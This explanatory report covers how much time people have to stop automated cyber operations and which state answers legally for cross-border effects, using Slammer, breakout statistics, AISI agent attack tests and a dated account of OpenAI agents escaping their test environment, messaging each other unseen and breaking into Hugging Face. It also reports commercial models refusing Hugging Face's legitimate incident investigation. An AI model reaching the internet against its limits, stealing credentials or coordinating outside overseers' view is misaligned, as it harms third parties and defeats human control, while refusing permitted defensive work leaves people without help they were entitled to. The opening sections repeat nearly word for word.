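# Human intervention in automated cyber operations: how much time there is, and which state answers for cross-border effects

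## What is an automated cyber operation, and what does it mean for a person to intervene?

An automated cyber operation is activity against computer systems in which software carries out steps without a person approving each one. Governments run such operations to spy on or sabotage one another, criminals run them for money, and companies run them to test and defend networks. The best-known kind uses a worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without help. Such software works faster than people do, so an operation can stray and do damage before anyone understands what is happening. When it damages computers in another country, it also raises the legal question of which state, if any, must answer for the harm.

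In every automated cyber operation, someone picks the target, writes or buys the software and starts it. How much anyone can still do afterwards varies a great deal and depends first on which parts of the operation the software handles by itself.

### The stages of an operation

A cyber operation broadly consists of entry (getting into a first computer), spread (moving from there to others) and effect. The effect is what the operation is meant to do, such as copying or locking files, wiping a disk, or making a machine misbehave. Some operations skip the spread because the first computer is the target.

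Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, shows how people and software can divide these stages. The United States and Israel reportedly built the worm, which targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It needed human help to get into the plant's computers, but then worked without real-time instructions from its makers (Liivoja and Väljataga 2021, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*). Once inside, it changed the setting that controls how fast the centrifuges spin (Haataja 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*).

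The makers had to plan it that way because they could not expect an internet connection inside the plant. For the same reason, they could not count on being able to order the worm to stop. Almost all their influence came from the preparation, which was extensive. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar who wrote the chapter on autonomy in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, quotes an estimate by the security company Symantec that the full cycle may have taken six months and five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers.

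Software can take over entry too. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, programs searched rival systems for weaknesses, attacked them and repaired their own side's software, and human operators could not intervene. The programs had to decide which teams to attack and where to use limited resources. A contest among prepared machines is an easier setting than a live foreign network. In 2021, Liivoja and Väljataga still thought highly autonomous tools for operating in an adversary's networks were rather rare in practice, but that judgement has dated quickly.

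### Automated and autonomous

Automated and autonomous systems differ, although writers often use the two words interchangeably. A firewall, the filter at the edge of a network, is automated. It checks each piece of traffic against rules that somebody wrote beforehand, then blocks it or lets it through, and that person could have listed every response in advance. An autonomous cyber capability chooses its own actions or targets, within its instructions, without real-time human approval. Its operator sets a goal and some limits but cannot foresee the exact sequence of steps. McFarland suggests using this unpredictability as the marker of autonomy for legal purposes.

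The line between automated and autonomous operations is not sharp. A simple worm follows a fixed recipe, yet its author cannot predict which machines it will reach. McFarland declines to set a threshold, and Haataja treats autonomy as a matter of degree that can differ from one function of a system to another. Liivoja and Väljataga use the broadest definition, the ability to perform some task without real-time interaction with an operator, which covers even a firewall. Readers of the legal literature therefore have to check which meaning an author is using.

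McFarland's larger argument is that autonomy is itself a form of control. Suppose a program is instructed to damage any machine that fits a stored description and otherwise to keep searching. The programmer selected the targets in advance, although the program may appear to be selecting them. The argument is convincing for fixed instructions but harder to accept fully for software that adapts or learns. McFarland grants that the operator of such software may not know the precise rules it is following at a given moment, but answers that the learning process must count as the operator's intent. That seems to me more a decision about who should bear the consequences than a description of control.

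## What is an automated cyber operation, and what does it mean for a person to intervene?

An automated cyber operation is activity against computer systems in which software carries out steps without a person approving each one. Governments run such operations to spy on or sabotage one another, criminals run them for money, and companies run them to test and defend networks. The best-known kind uses a worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without help. Such software works faster than people, so an operation can stray and do damage before anyone understands what is happening. When it damages computers in another country, it also raises the legal question of which state, if any, is responsible.

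In every automated cyber operation, people pick the target, write or buy the software, and start it. How much anyone can still do afterwards depends first on which parts of the operation the software handles by itself.

### The stages of an operation

A cyber operation broadly has three stages: entry, spread and effect. Entry means getting into a first computer, and spread means moving from there to others. The effect is the operation's purpose, such as copying or locking files, wiping a disk, or making a machine malfunction. Some operations skip the spread because the first computer is the target.

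Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, shows how people and software can divide these stages. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to target the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The worm needed human help to get into the plant's computers, but from then on it worked without real-time instructions from its makers (Liivoja and Väljataga 2021, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*). Once inside, it changed the setting that controls how fast the centrifuges spin (Haataja 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*).

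The makers had to plan it that way because they could not expect an internet connection inside the plant. For the same reason, they could not count on being able to order the worm to stop. They influenced the operation almost entirely through their preparation, which was extensive. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar who wrote the chapter on autonomy in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, quotes an estimate by the security company Symantec that the full cycle may have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus testers and managers.

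Software can also break into systems without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, programs searched rival systems for weaknesses, attacked them and repaired their own side's software. The programs had to choose which teams to attack and how to use limited resources, and human operators could not step in. Attacking prepared machines in a contest is easier than operating in a live foreign network. In 2021, Liivoja and Väljataga still thought highly autonomous tools for operating in an adversary's networks were rather rare in practice, but that judgement is already out of date.

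### Automated and autonomous

Automated and autonomous cyber capabilities are different, although writers often use the two terms interchangeably. A firewall, the filter at the edge of a network, is automated. It checks each piece of traffic against rules written beforehand, then blocks it or lets it through, and whoever wrote the rules could have listed every response in advance. An autonomous cyber capability chooses its own actions or targets, within its instructions, without real-time human approval. Its operator sets a goal and some limits but cannot foresee the exact sequence of steps. McFarland suggests using this unpredictability as the marker of autonomy for legal purposes.

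The line between automated and autonomous operations is not sharp. A simple worm follows fixed instructions, yet its author cannot predict which machines it will reach. McFarland declines to set a threshold, and Haataja treats autonomy as a matter of degree that can differ from one function of a system to another. Liivoja and Väljataga use the broadest definition, the ability to perform some task without real-time interaction with an operator, under which even a firewall is autonomous. Anyone reading the legal literature has to check which meaning an author is using.

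McFarland argues more broadly that autonomy is itself a form of control. If a programmer instructs a program to damage any machine that fits a stored description and otherwise to keep searching, the programmer has already selected the targets. This argument is convincing for fixed instructions but harder to accept in full for software that adapts or learns because, as McFarland grants, the operator may not know the precise rules the system is following at a given moment. He answers that the learning process must count as the operator's intent, which sounds more like a decision about who should bear the consequences than a description of control. Still, he is right that people exercise most of their control early. Whether they keep any of it once the software is running depends on how they set up the operation.

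### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe that later control by a person's place in "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. For example, a defensive program might detect an intruder and trace the intrusion to a foreign server. With a person in the loop, the program proposes taking the server offline and waits for an analyst's approval. With a person on the loop, the program goes ahead while an analyst watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, the program goes ahead with no human involvement while it runs.

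This vocabulary developed around weapons. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces, includes supervised systems that an operator can override, because these too can select and engage targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that the 2023 revision kept the core of that definition and dropped the word "human" before "operator", but defined an operator as a person. Haataja points out, however, that the US policy expressly excludes cyberspace systems, and that states generally have no specific public policy on autonomous cyber capabilities.

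A person's role can change between stages of the same operation. An officer might approve the entry by hand, supervise the spread and have no part in the effect. Describing someone as "on the loop" can also overstate their control, since a supervisor with a stop button can intervene only if there is time to press it.

### When an intervention is late

Two lengths of time settle whether there is. The intervention window is the time between the first sign that an operation is going wrong and the moment after which nobody can prevent its effect. The response time is the time people need to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry it out. An intervention is late when

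detection time + decision time + action time > intervention window

In an invented example, a cyber agency in country A releases a program to wipe a criminal gang's servers. At 02:00 the program's log shows it contacting a machine that is not on its target list, the booking system of a hospital in country D. The program will wipe that system at 02:45, which leaves 45 minutes to stop it. The duty officer notices the log entry after 20 minutes. Reaching a supervisor and a lawyer and getting a decision takes another 25, and sending the stop order and waiting for it to work takes 10. The order therefore takes effect after 55 minutes, ten minutes after the hospital has lost its bookings. If the agency had let the duty officer stop the program without approval, and the officer had decided in 5 minutes, the total would have been 35 minutes and the bookings would have survived.

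The window opens when the sign exists, whether or not anybody has seen it, so detection counts as part of the response. Each effect also has its own window. If the program had wiped a neighbouring machine at 02:05, no officer could plausibly have saved it. A machine due for wiping at 04:00 would have been safe even with the slow decision, so a late intervention can still be worth making. In some operations the first sign is the damage itself, which means the window is zero and no response is fast enough.

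The person who intervenes need not work for the operator. Staff at the hospital, or at the company hosting its system, might disconnect it first. They would see different signs at different times, so the time available to intervene has to be calculated separately for each group.

Liivoja and Väljataga doubt that real-time intervention is the right goal. People want autonomous tools because the tools outperform them in speed, precision or data handling, and having an operator second-guess every step would defeat the purpose. In their view, the burden shifts to commanders and developers, who can foresee and shape a system's behaviour before it is released. This is a good argument against requiring an operator to approve every step, but a much weaker one against having a supervisor who intervenes rarely, when something has clearly gone wrong. Whether that supervisor can intervene effectively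 depends on how much time is available.

### Why the effects cross borders

Nobody in country A aimed the program at country D; it got there because of how computer systems connect. Haataja points out that an autonomous weapon is normally a machine operated by software, whereas a cyber capability is software that its users can distribute or duplicate across many systems and networks. A program can therefore be in many places at once, unlike an aircraft that strays.

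Offices worldwide run the same operating systems and business programs, so software that works against one copy will usually work against copies abroad. Cloud hosting can also put unrelated customers in the same data centre. In the invented case, the gang and the hospital might rent space in the same one, located in country B and owned by a company from country C. Suppliers create another path. A firm that maintains software for hundreds of clients often has a standing connection into each of them, so a problem at the firm can reach them all, wherever they are.

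Operators also often route operations through servers in third countries that have no part in the dispute, sometimes to hide and sometimes because they could rent a machine there. A victim who traces the traffic finds the third country first, and a response aimed at the server takes effect there too. One program that goes wrong can so involve four or five states, even though only one of them made any decisions.

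### The two conditions of state responsibility

The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001) set out when a state answers for a wrongful act. Under Article 2, conduct is internationally wrongful when it is attributable to the state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. Attribution here means treating conduct as the act of a state, whereas forensic analysts use the word for finding out who carried out an operation, which is a question of evidence.

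Both conditions must hold. If a private gang launches a worm on its own, the first condition may fail even if the damage abroad is enormous. If a government agency launches it, the first condition is usually easy to meet, and the question becomes whether the worm's effects breached an obligation the state owed to the victim state. The Articles do not list those obligations, which come from treaties and custom. According to the Commission's commentary, whether a breach requires intent, carelessness or actual damage depends on the obligation.

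The commentary also states that a state can act only through human beings, so an act of the state must involve some action or omission by a person or a group. In an automated operation, the legally relevant conduct is therefore that of the agency that released the program, or of the officials who could have stopped it and did not. Omissions count as much as actions. The International Law Commission cites the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did nothing to warn other states. It also cites a 1907 convention on automatic contact mines, under which a neutral state is responsible for the combination of laying mines off its coast and failing to give the required notice. Lawyers did not need to treat the mine as the actor, even though it went off with nobody present.

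Neither condition contains a time limit, so an intervention that came late, in the sense of the sum above, does not by itself excuse a state or make it responsible. The effect of lateness depends on the particular obligation, and it matters mainly where compliance depends on how much effort the state made. Under Article 3, a state also cannot escape responsibility by showing that its own law allowed the operation.

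### What authority the Articles and the Tallinn Manual have

The International Law Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts, and its Articles are not a treaty. In 2001 the UN General Assembly took note of the Articles and commended them to governments, but left open whether to adopt them, according to a later United Nations report. The question was still open in late 2025, when several delegations asked for a convention and others feared that negotiations would upset a careful balance, according to the summary of the latest debate in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. The Assembly adopted its resolution on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*, and will take up the subject again in 2028.

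The Articles bind states only so far as they restate customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states consistently do and accept as law, and how far they do so is disputed. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) statement describes them as part codification and part proposal. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) accepts that states rely on many of them as an authoritative guide, but says that some go beyond existing custom. The two conditions are nevertheless well established. The International Law Commission traces them to a 1938 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, and the International Court of Justice applied them in 1980 to the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran.

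The Tallinn Manual 2.0 ranks lower. It is a 2017 restatement by nineteen international law experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence led the drafting, but NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page says that the text represents only the experts' views, not those of NATO or any state. Legal advisers use it heavily because no other text covers the subject as fully. Liivoja and Väljataga note, however, that its definitions of worms and software agents mention that these work autonomously, but that it does not examine the legal consequences. The centre has since begun a third edition and, in NATO CCDCOE's *The CCDCOE Invites Experts to Contribute to the Tallinn Manual 3.0*, asked for suggestions that take account of newer state practice. The experts could not agree on some points. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*,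 a 2026 conference report, identifies the most stubborn disagreement as how serious a cyber operation must be to count as an "attack" under the law of armed conflict, on which states still differ.

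## How quickly do automated cyber operations take effect?

In the invented case of the hospital's booking system, the duty officer had 45 minutes. Reported times for real operations range from seconds to many months, partly because people time them between different points. Researchers usually time a worm from its release until it has reached most of the machines it can infect. Security companies time how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer to the second. The intervention window opens only at the first sign of trouble, which can't come before the operation begins, so each figure is the most time anyone could have had to stop the spread.

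### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began infecting computers shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had already released a patch for. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) called it the fastest computer worm in history.

Researchers measured the spread of the Slammer worm with a "network telescope", a range of unused internet addresses where almost any arriving traffic is suspicious. Slammer picked the addresses it probed at random, so if a monitored range makes up one ten-thousandth of the internet and receives 100 probes in a second, the worm must be sending about a million probes a second overall. The researchers used the rise in that rate to estimate how fast the number of infected machines was growing. Their best record came from a University of Wisconsin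 laboratory that logged every packet sent to an unused network, but a fault interrupted the recording about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak.

A network telescope detects an infected machine only when that machine probes it, which may be some time after the infection. Because of mistakes in the worm's random-number generator, some copies would never have probed the monitored addresses. The researchers therefore could not count infections directly in the first minutes, the period that matters most here. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treat that as a minimum.

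Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. After about three minutes the worm reached its full rate of more than 55 million probes a second. Growth then slowed because Slammer had clogged the networks it needed to spread. Within ten minutes of its release it had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines. The researchers inferred the 90 per cent figure from the probing rate, so it is less exact than it sounds.

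The harm from the Slammer worm came from the traffic it generated; it carried no destructive instructions. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency-call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals. About 43 per cent of the infected machines were in the United States, 12 per cent in South Korea and 6 per cent in China. Nobody has found the machine where the outbreak started, so nobody knows which borders the worm crossed first.

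Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and could be blocked without disturbing much else. This was quick by ordinary standards, but Moore and colleagues conclude that it did nothing to limit the spread, because the earliest blocking began long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Blocking still helped, because infected machines went on flooding networks for hours and the filters reduced that traffic.

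### What a minute of delay costs

While a worm has plenty of uninfected machines left to find, its growth follows a simple formula:

infected machines after time *t* = infected machines at the start × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

At a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the number of infected machines grows by a factor of about 133 each minute. If someone could have switched Slammer off everywhere at once, doing so one minute after the first infection would have left about 130 machines infected. Waiting two minutes would have left nearly 18,000.

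The one-second margin in the measurement matters more than it seems, because the formula compounds it. The table applies the formula to both ends of the range and to Code Red, a 2001 worm whose numbers doubled about every 37 minutes.

| Doubling time | Growth in one minute | Time from one infected machine to 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 seconds (Slammer, fastest estimate) | 256 times | 2 minutes 1 second |
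| 8.5 seconds (Slammer, central estimate) | 133 times | 2 minutes 18 seconds |
| 9.5 seconds (Slammer, slowest estimate) | 80 times | 2 minutes 34 seconds |
| 37 minutes (Code Red) | 1.02 times | 10 hours |

The times in the last column are too short for Slammer, since they leave out congestion and the growing share of probes that hit machines already infected. The two worms still differed in how much a delay mattered. A minute's delay against Code Red allowed 2 per cent more infections, and an administrator who noticed it in the morning could still protect most vulnerable machines by midday. Against Slammer, a minute's delay mattered a great deal at the start but very little ten minutes later, when almost all the vulnerable machines were already infected.

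Slammer is a single, old case, and Moore and colleagues say the flaw it used suited a fast worm unusually well. They still warn against treating its speed as an exception. Code Red had to wait for replies from the machines it tried, whereas Slammer was small enough to send in a single message and needed no reply, and they expected other small worms to spread as fast. They also calculated that a worm of this kind could infect a population of only 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour, so less common software would also be at risk. Their argument shows that such speed is possible but not that it is typical, and most intrusions today do not involve a worm.

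### Intrusions that people steer

For intrusions in which a person directs the tools, the usual measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer entered to a second one. The figures in circulation in 2026 come from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). CrowdStrike is an American security company, and its averages for criminal intrusions fell every year:

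| Year | Average breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

CrowdStrike describes the latest change as a 65 per cent increase in speed, equivalent to a 40 per cent fall in time. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds. A year earlier the record was 51 seconds, according to an interview with the company's Adam Meyers in CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026).

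These figures cover financially motivated criminals, not states. They come from what CrowdStrike's analysts saw, largely in customers' systems, and those customers are not a random sample. The chart of yearly averages gives neither the number of intrusions nor the median. A few slow cases can raise an average, so the typical criminal may well be faster than 29 minutes. CrowdStrike also sells defences against these intrusions, and its chief executive argues in the same document that defenders need a single platform able to act at the speed of the attacker. That commercial interest is a reason to doubt the exact figures, but the direction of the trend over five years of the same company's data is harder to dismiss.

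Breakout time also misses a good deal of harm, since an intruder can do damage without reaching a second computer. In one case CrowdStrike describes, a criminal persuaded an employee of an American law firm by telephone to grant remote access to a workstation. Within three minutes the intruder tried to send files out with a transfer program, but the firewall blocked the connection. A little over four minutes after entry the intruder began moving files to Google Drive instead, and the attempt continued until about an hour and 25 minutes after entry. CrowdStrike's analysts detected it before the copying was complete.

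A defender therefore had about four minutes to prevent any loss in this theft, but perhaps an hour to save most of the files. A headline about theft "within four minutes" is accurate but leaves out most of the time in which a person could have helped.

### AI agents in a simulated network

An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of steps with little or no human direction. In principle, it could combine an intruder's flexibility with a worm's speed. To test whether models can link the many steps of a real attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In the 32-step attack, the agent starts without passwords and has to reach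 a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

In the first round of tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths, so the ranking of the models is much less certain than the finding that both can complete all 32 steps.

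The 20 hours describes how long the attack would take a human expert, not how long it takes an agent. AISI charts the agents' progress against tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so its charts don't show how many minutes the agents took. The closest figure to a running time is in a news article, *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, which says GPT-5.5 took roughly 10 minutes to solve a separate puzzle, working out how a program functions, that was rated at 12 human hours. That would be about 70 times faster than the expert. At the same ratio, the 20-hour attack would take 17 minutes, but this estimate is unreliable because an agent crossing a network has to wait for scans and commands to finish on other machines.

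AISI also reports that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete doubled about every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and that both models then exceeded this trend. The doubling means that agents can take on longer jobs without help, with length again measured in human hours. It does not measure how fast they attack.

AISI's simulated networks were small and had no defenders, and each test began with the attacker already inside. The institute says its results do not show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. The tests also did not measure how much time people would have to intervene, because nobody was there to do so.

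### Are state operations slower?

Stuxnet took an estimated six months to develop, so 29 minutes seems the wrong scale for state operations. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that such slowness is hard to avoid. He describes cyber operations as subversion, in which the attacker secretly finds weaknesses in someone else's system and turns it against its owner. The attacker wants speed, intense effects and control over those effects, but improving one tends to weaken the others. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, so the operation is more likely to fail or have unintended effects. A more damaging effect usually requires deeper access, which takes longer to obtain and gives the victim more chances to notice.

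Maschmeyer tested this on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that the trade-off had limited the strategic value of all of them. Five operations from one conflict are a narrow basis for a general law, but the mechanism is plausible. It does not conflict with the measurements of Slammer, because Maschmeyer's speed includes the months of preparation, whereas Moore and colleagues measured from release. Slammer also fits his pattern, since it spread very fast and its author had no control over where it went. So does NotPetya, the destructive worm of 2017, which did severe damage far outside Ukraine.

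AI agents most directly affect the effort of preparing an operation. Much of that effort is skilled labour, such as mapping a network and finding a way through it, and AISI's simulation consists of this kind of work. Agents have also done it outside the laboratory. According to *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), an AI system carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work in GTG-1002, a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. For espionage and theft, where the attacker needs little more than access, Maschmeyer's claim that operations must be slow looks weaker than it did in 2021.

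The argument that cyber operations are slow is stronger for precise sabotage. Attackers needed more than access to the building to learn how to damage one model of centrifuge without alerting its operators, and testing the method required equipment that no language model can supply. States also hold back finished operations until they have a political use for them, and faster software does not shorten that wait.

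The trade-off between speed and control may well persist, too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, an example of fast agents exceeding their limits. An agent could conceivably improve control instead, by checking each machine before acting and recognising a hospital where a fixed worm would not. The tests described above measured whether agents finished an attack, not whether they could make such distinctions. If Maschmeyer is right that speed reduces control, the operations that leave people the least time to intervene will also be the most likely to need intervention.

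### Where a person has time

A person on the operator's side has the most time to intervene during preparation. Even if agents cut preparation from months to days, somebody still decides to launch, and nothing irreversible has happened yet. The victim usually can't use this time because there is nothing to see.

Attackers can break into systems quickly, and states are not noticeably slower at this than criminals. In a report on the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) found that, where working sample code for exploiting a flaw had been published, 88 per cent of the attacks it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. Two groups linked to China attacked within 24 hours of the announcement of one serious flaw. After another flaw was announced in April 2026, CrowdStrike found activity linked to Belarus in just over 20 hours. Defenders can read the same announcements, but a person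 may have less than a day to repair a system before the first intruder arrives.

People have the least time to intervene while an attack is spreading. They had minutes in total to respond to a worm like Slammer, and about half an hour before the average criminal in CrowdStrike's data reached a second machine. Agents probably fall between the two, but the published tests do not show where.

The time until an operation takes effect varies most. The effect can coincide with the spread, as Slammer's congestion did, or come much later. Boboila and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to damage physical equipment, such as pumps or circuit breakers, normally has to get through the office network first, and can be caught at each step. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese state-linked groups often break in to establish long-term access for collecting intelligence, so an intrusion that took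 a day to begin may last for months. Moore and colleagues were more worried by a worm that would infect everything in ten minutes, then stop probing and lie dormant. They thought people would need hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines.

A pause like this gives people time to intervene only if someone notices the intrusion, and the operator decides how long the pause lasts. The agency in the invented case could have written its program to wipe each machine on arrival. Because the program waited until 02:45, someone could still have saved the hospital's bookings.

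## How long do people take to notice, decide and act?

The duty officer in the invented case needed 20 minutes to notice the problem, 25 to get a decision and 10 to act. Real response times are harder to find, because companies and governments seldom publish the hour when each person learned something. One exception is the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because both companies published dated accounts of what happened in July 2026.

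According to Boboila and colleagues, detection software runs all the time and scripts carry out many defensive actions, but human analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose how to respond. Detection software also adds delay because it checks recent data at intervals. An event that begins and ends between two checks may leave no trace, and a defender learns whether an action worked at the next check at the earliest.

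Someone in an organisation can also notice a problem weeks before anyone able to stop the operation hears of it. For measuring response time, detection is complete only when someone who can stop the operation knows about the problem. This delay mattered a good deal at OpenAI.

### What people at OpenAI had seen before the intrusion

In May 2026 OpenAI was training new models in an environment meant to keep many of them off the internet. On 26 May at 18:24 UTC, agents reached the internet anyway, according to the technical report that OpenAI published three months later. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an internal service, as well as cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the next incident, nearly six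 weeks later, did not know that the message exchange existed or why it mattered.

A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious traffic inside the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using the internal service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

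OpenAI does not explain the advice, but the likely reason is that a hacking test produces suspicious traffic by design, so the alert may have looked like evidence that the test was working. An officer supervising a state's offensive operation would face the same difficulty, because almost everything the software does would look alarming on any other network.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out the internal service. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day, found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline within hours. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

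The responders acted quickly but did not prevent the intrusion, because they only repaired a broken service and closed the route they had found. They did not know that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet for weeks, so they had no reason to ask whether the tests should restart.

There may have been an earlier sign. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers on 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Nobody has found evidence that this led to a breach. He argues that catching it could have prevented the July intrusion. That is possible, but staff noticed something on 27 June and let the test continue, so an alert in May would have helped only if the people who received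 it had judged it differently.

### The intrusion, 9 to 13 July

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for nearly 108 hours. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze) reports 1,135 actions on Friday 10 July, when the agents were mostly searching, and 7,677 on Saturday, or one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

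The count includes not only the break-in but also the first two days, when the agents worked mainly through other parties' systems and Hugging Face could hardly have been expected to see much of what they did. According to OpenAI's chronology, they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and first ran commands there at 16:07. Hugging Face had cut off their network access by 14:14 on Monday, at most 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first loss of data.

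Detection took most of that time. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised the alerts' severity as they should have, according to noze. The company eventually caught the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, puts the detection earlier that week, so probably on the Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company down.

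Hugging Face's staff used AI to work out what the agents had done, which took hours instead of the days they would normally expect. They first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The team then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Ordinary searches of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, so relying on them would have left most of the credentials in use.

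Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs used in this reconstruction while it was already stopping the intrusion. It cut access before it knew everything that had happened, and it would have lost more by waiting. Deciding to disconnect an intruder takes much less knowledge than working out which passwords to replace afterwards.

Nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* reports that people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle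 to monitor the data. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

### From the disclosure to the shutdown

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, dates the first communication between the companies to around 20 July, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. The customer enquiry may not have reached him.

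After the intrusion into Hugging Face ended, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about them at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, shortly after five in the morning at its San Francisco headquarters. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. By then the agents had stolen credentials that gave them access to 956 stored secrets, at 14:43, and one of them had created a new administrator account, at 16:48. To prevent the theft, people would have had to act within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert.

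OpenAI did not yet connect the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the last recovered action, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, but it had already done so because the intruder had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

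OpenAI first made its role public on 21 July, when it wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but it could mislead a reader about the break-in, which Hugging Face had stopped by itself. OpenAI learned of its own part in the break-in by comparing findings with Hugging Face.

The shutdown took place in stages:

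| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked the evaluation from starting at all, removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, and cut most of the research environment's outside connections |
| 23 July | Reported all workloads using the main model's family shut down, and locked away the models |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
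| 29 July | Shut down one more version of the model, which it had since found still in use |

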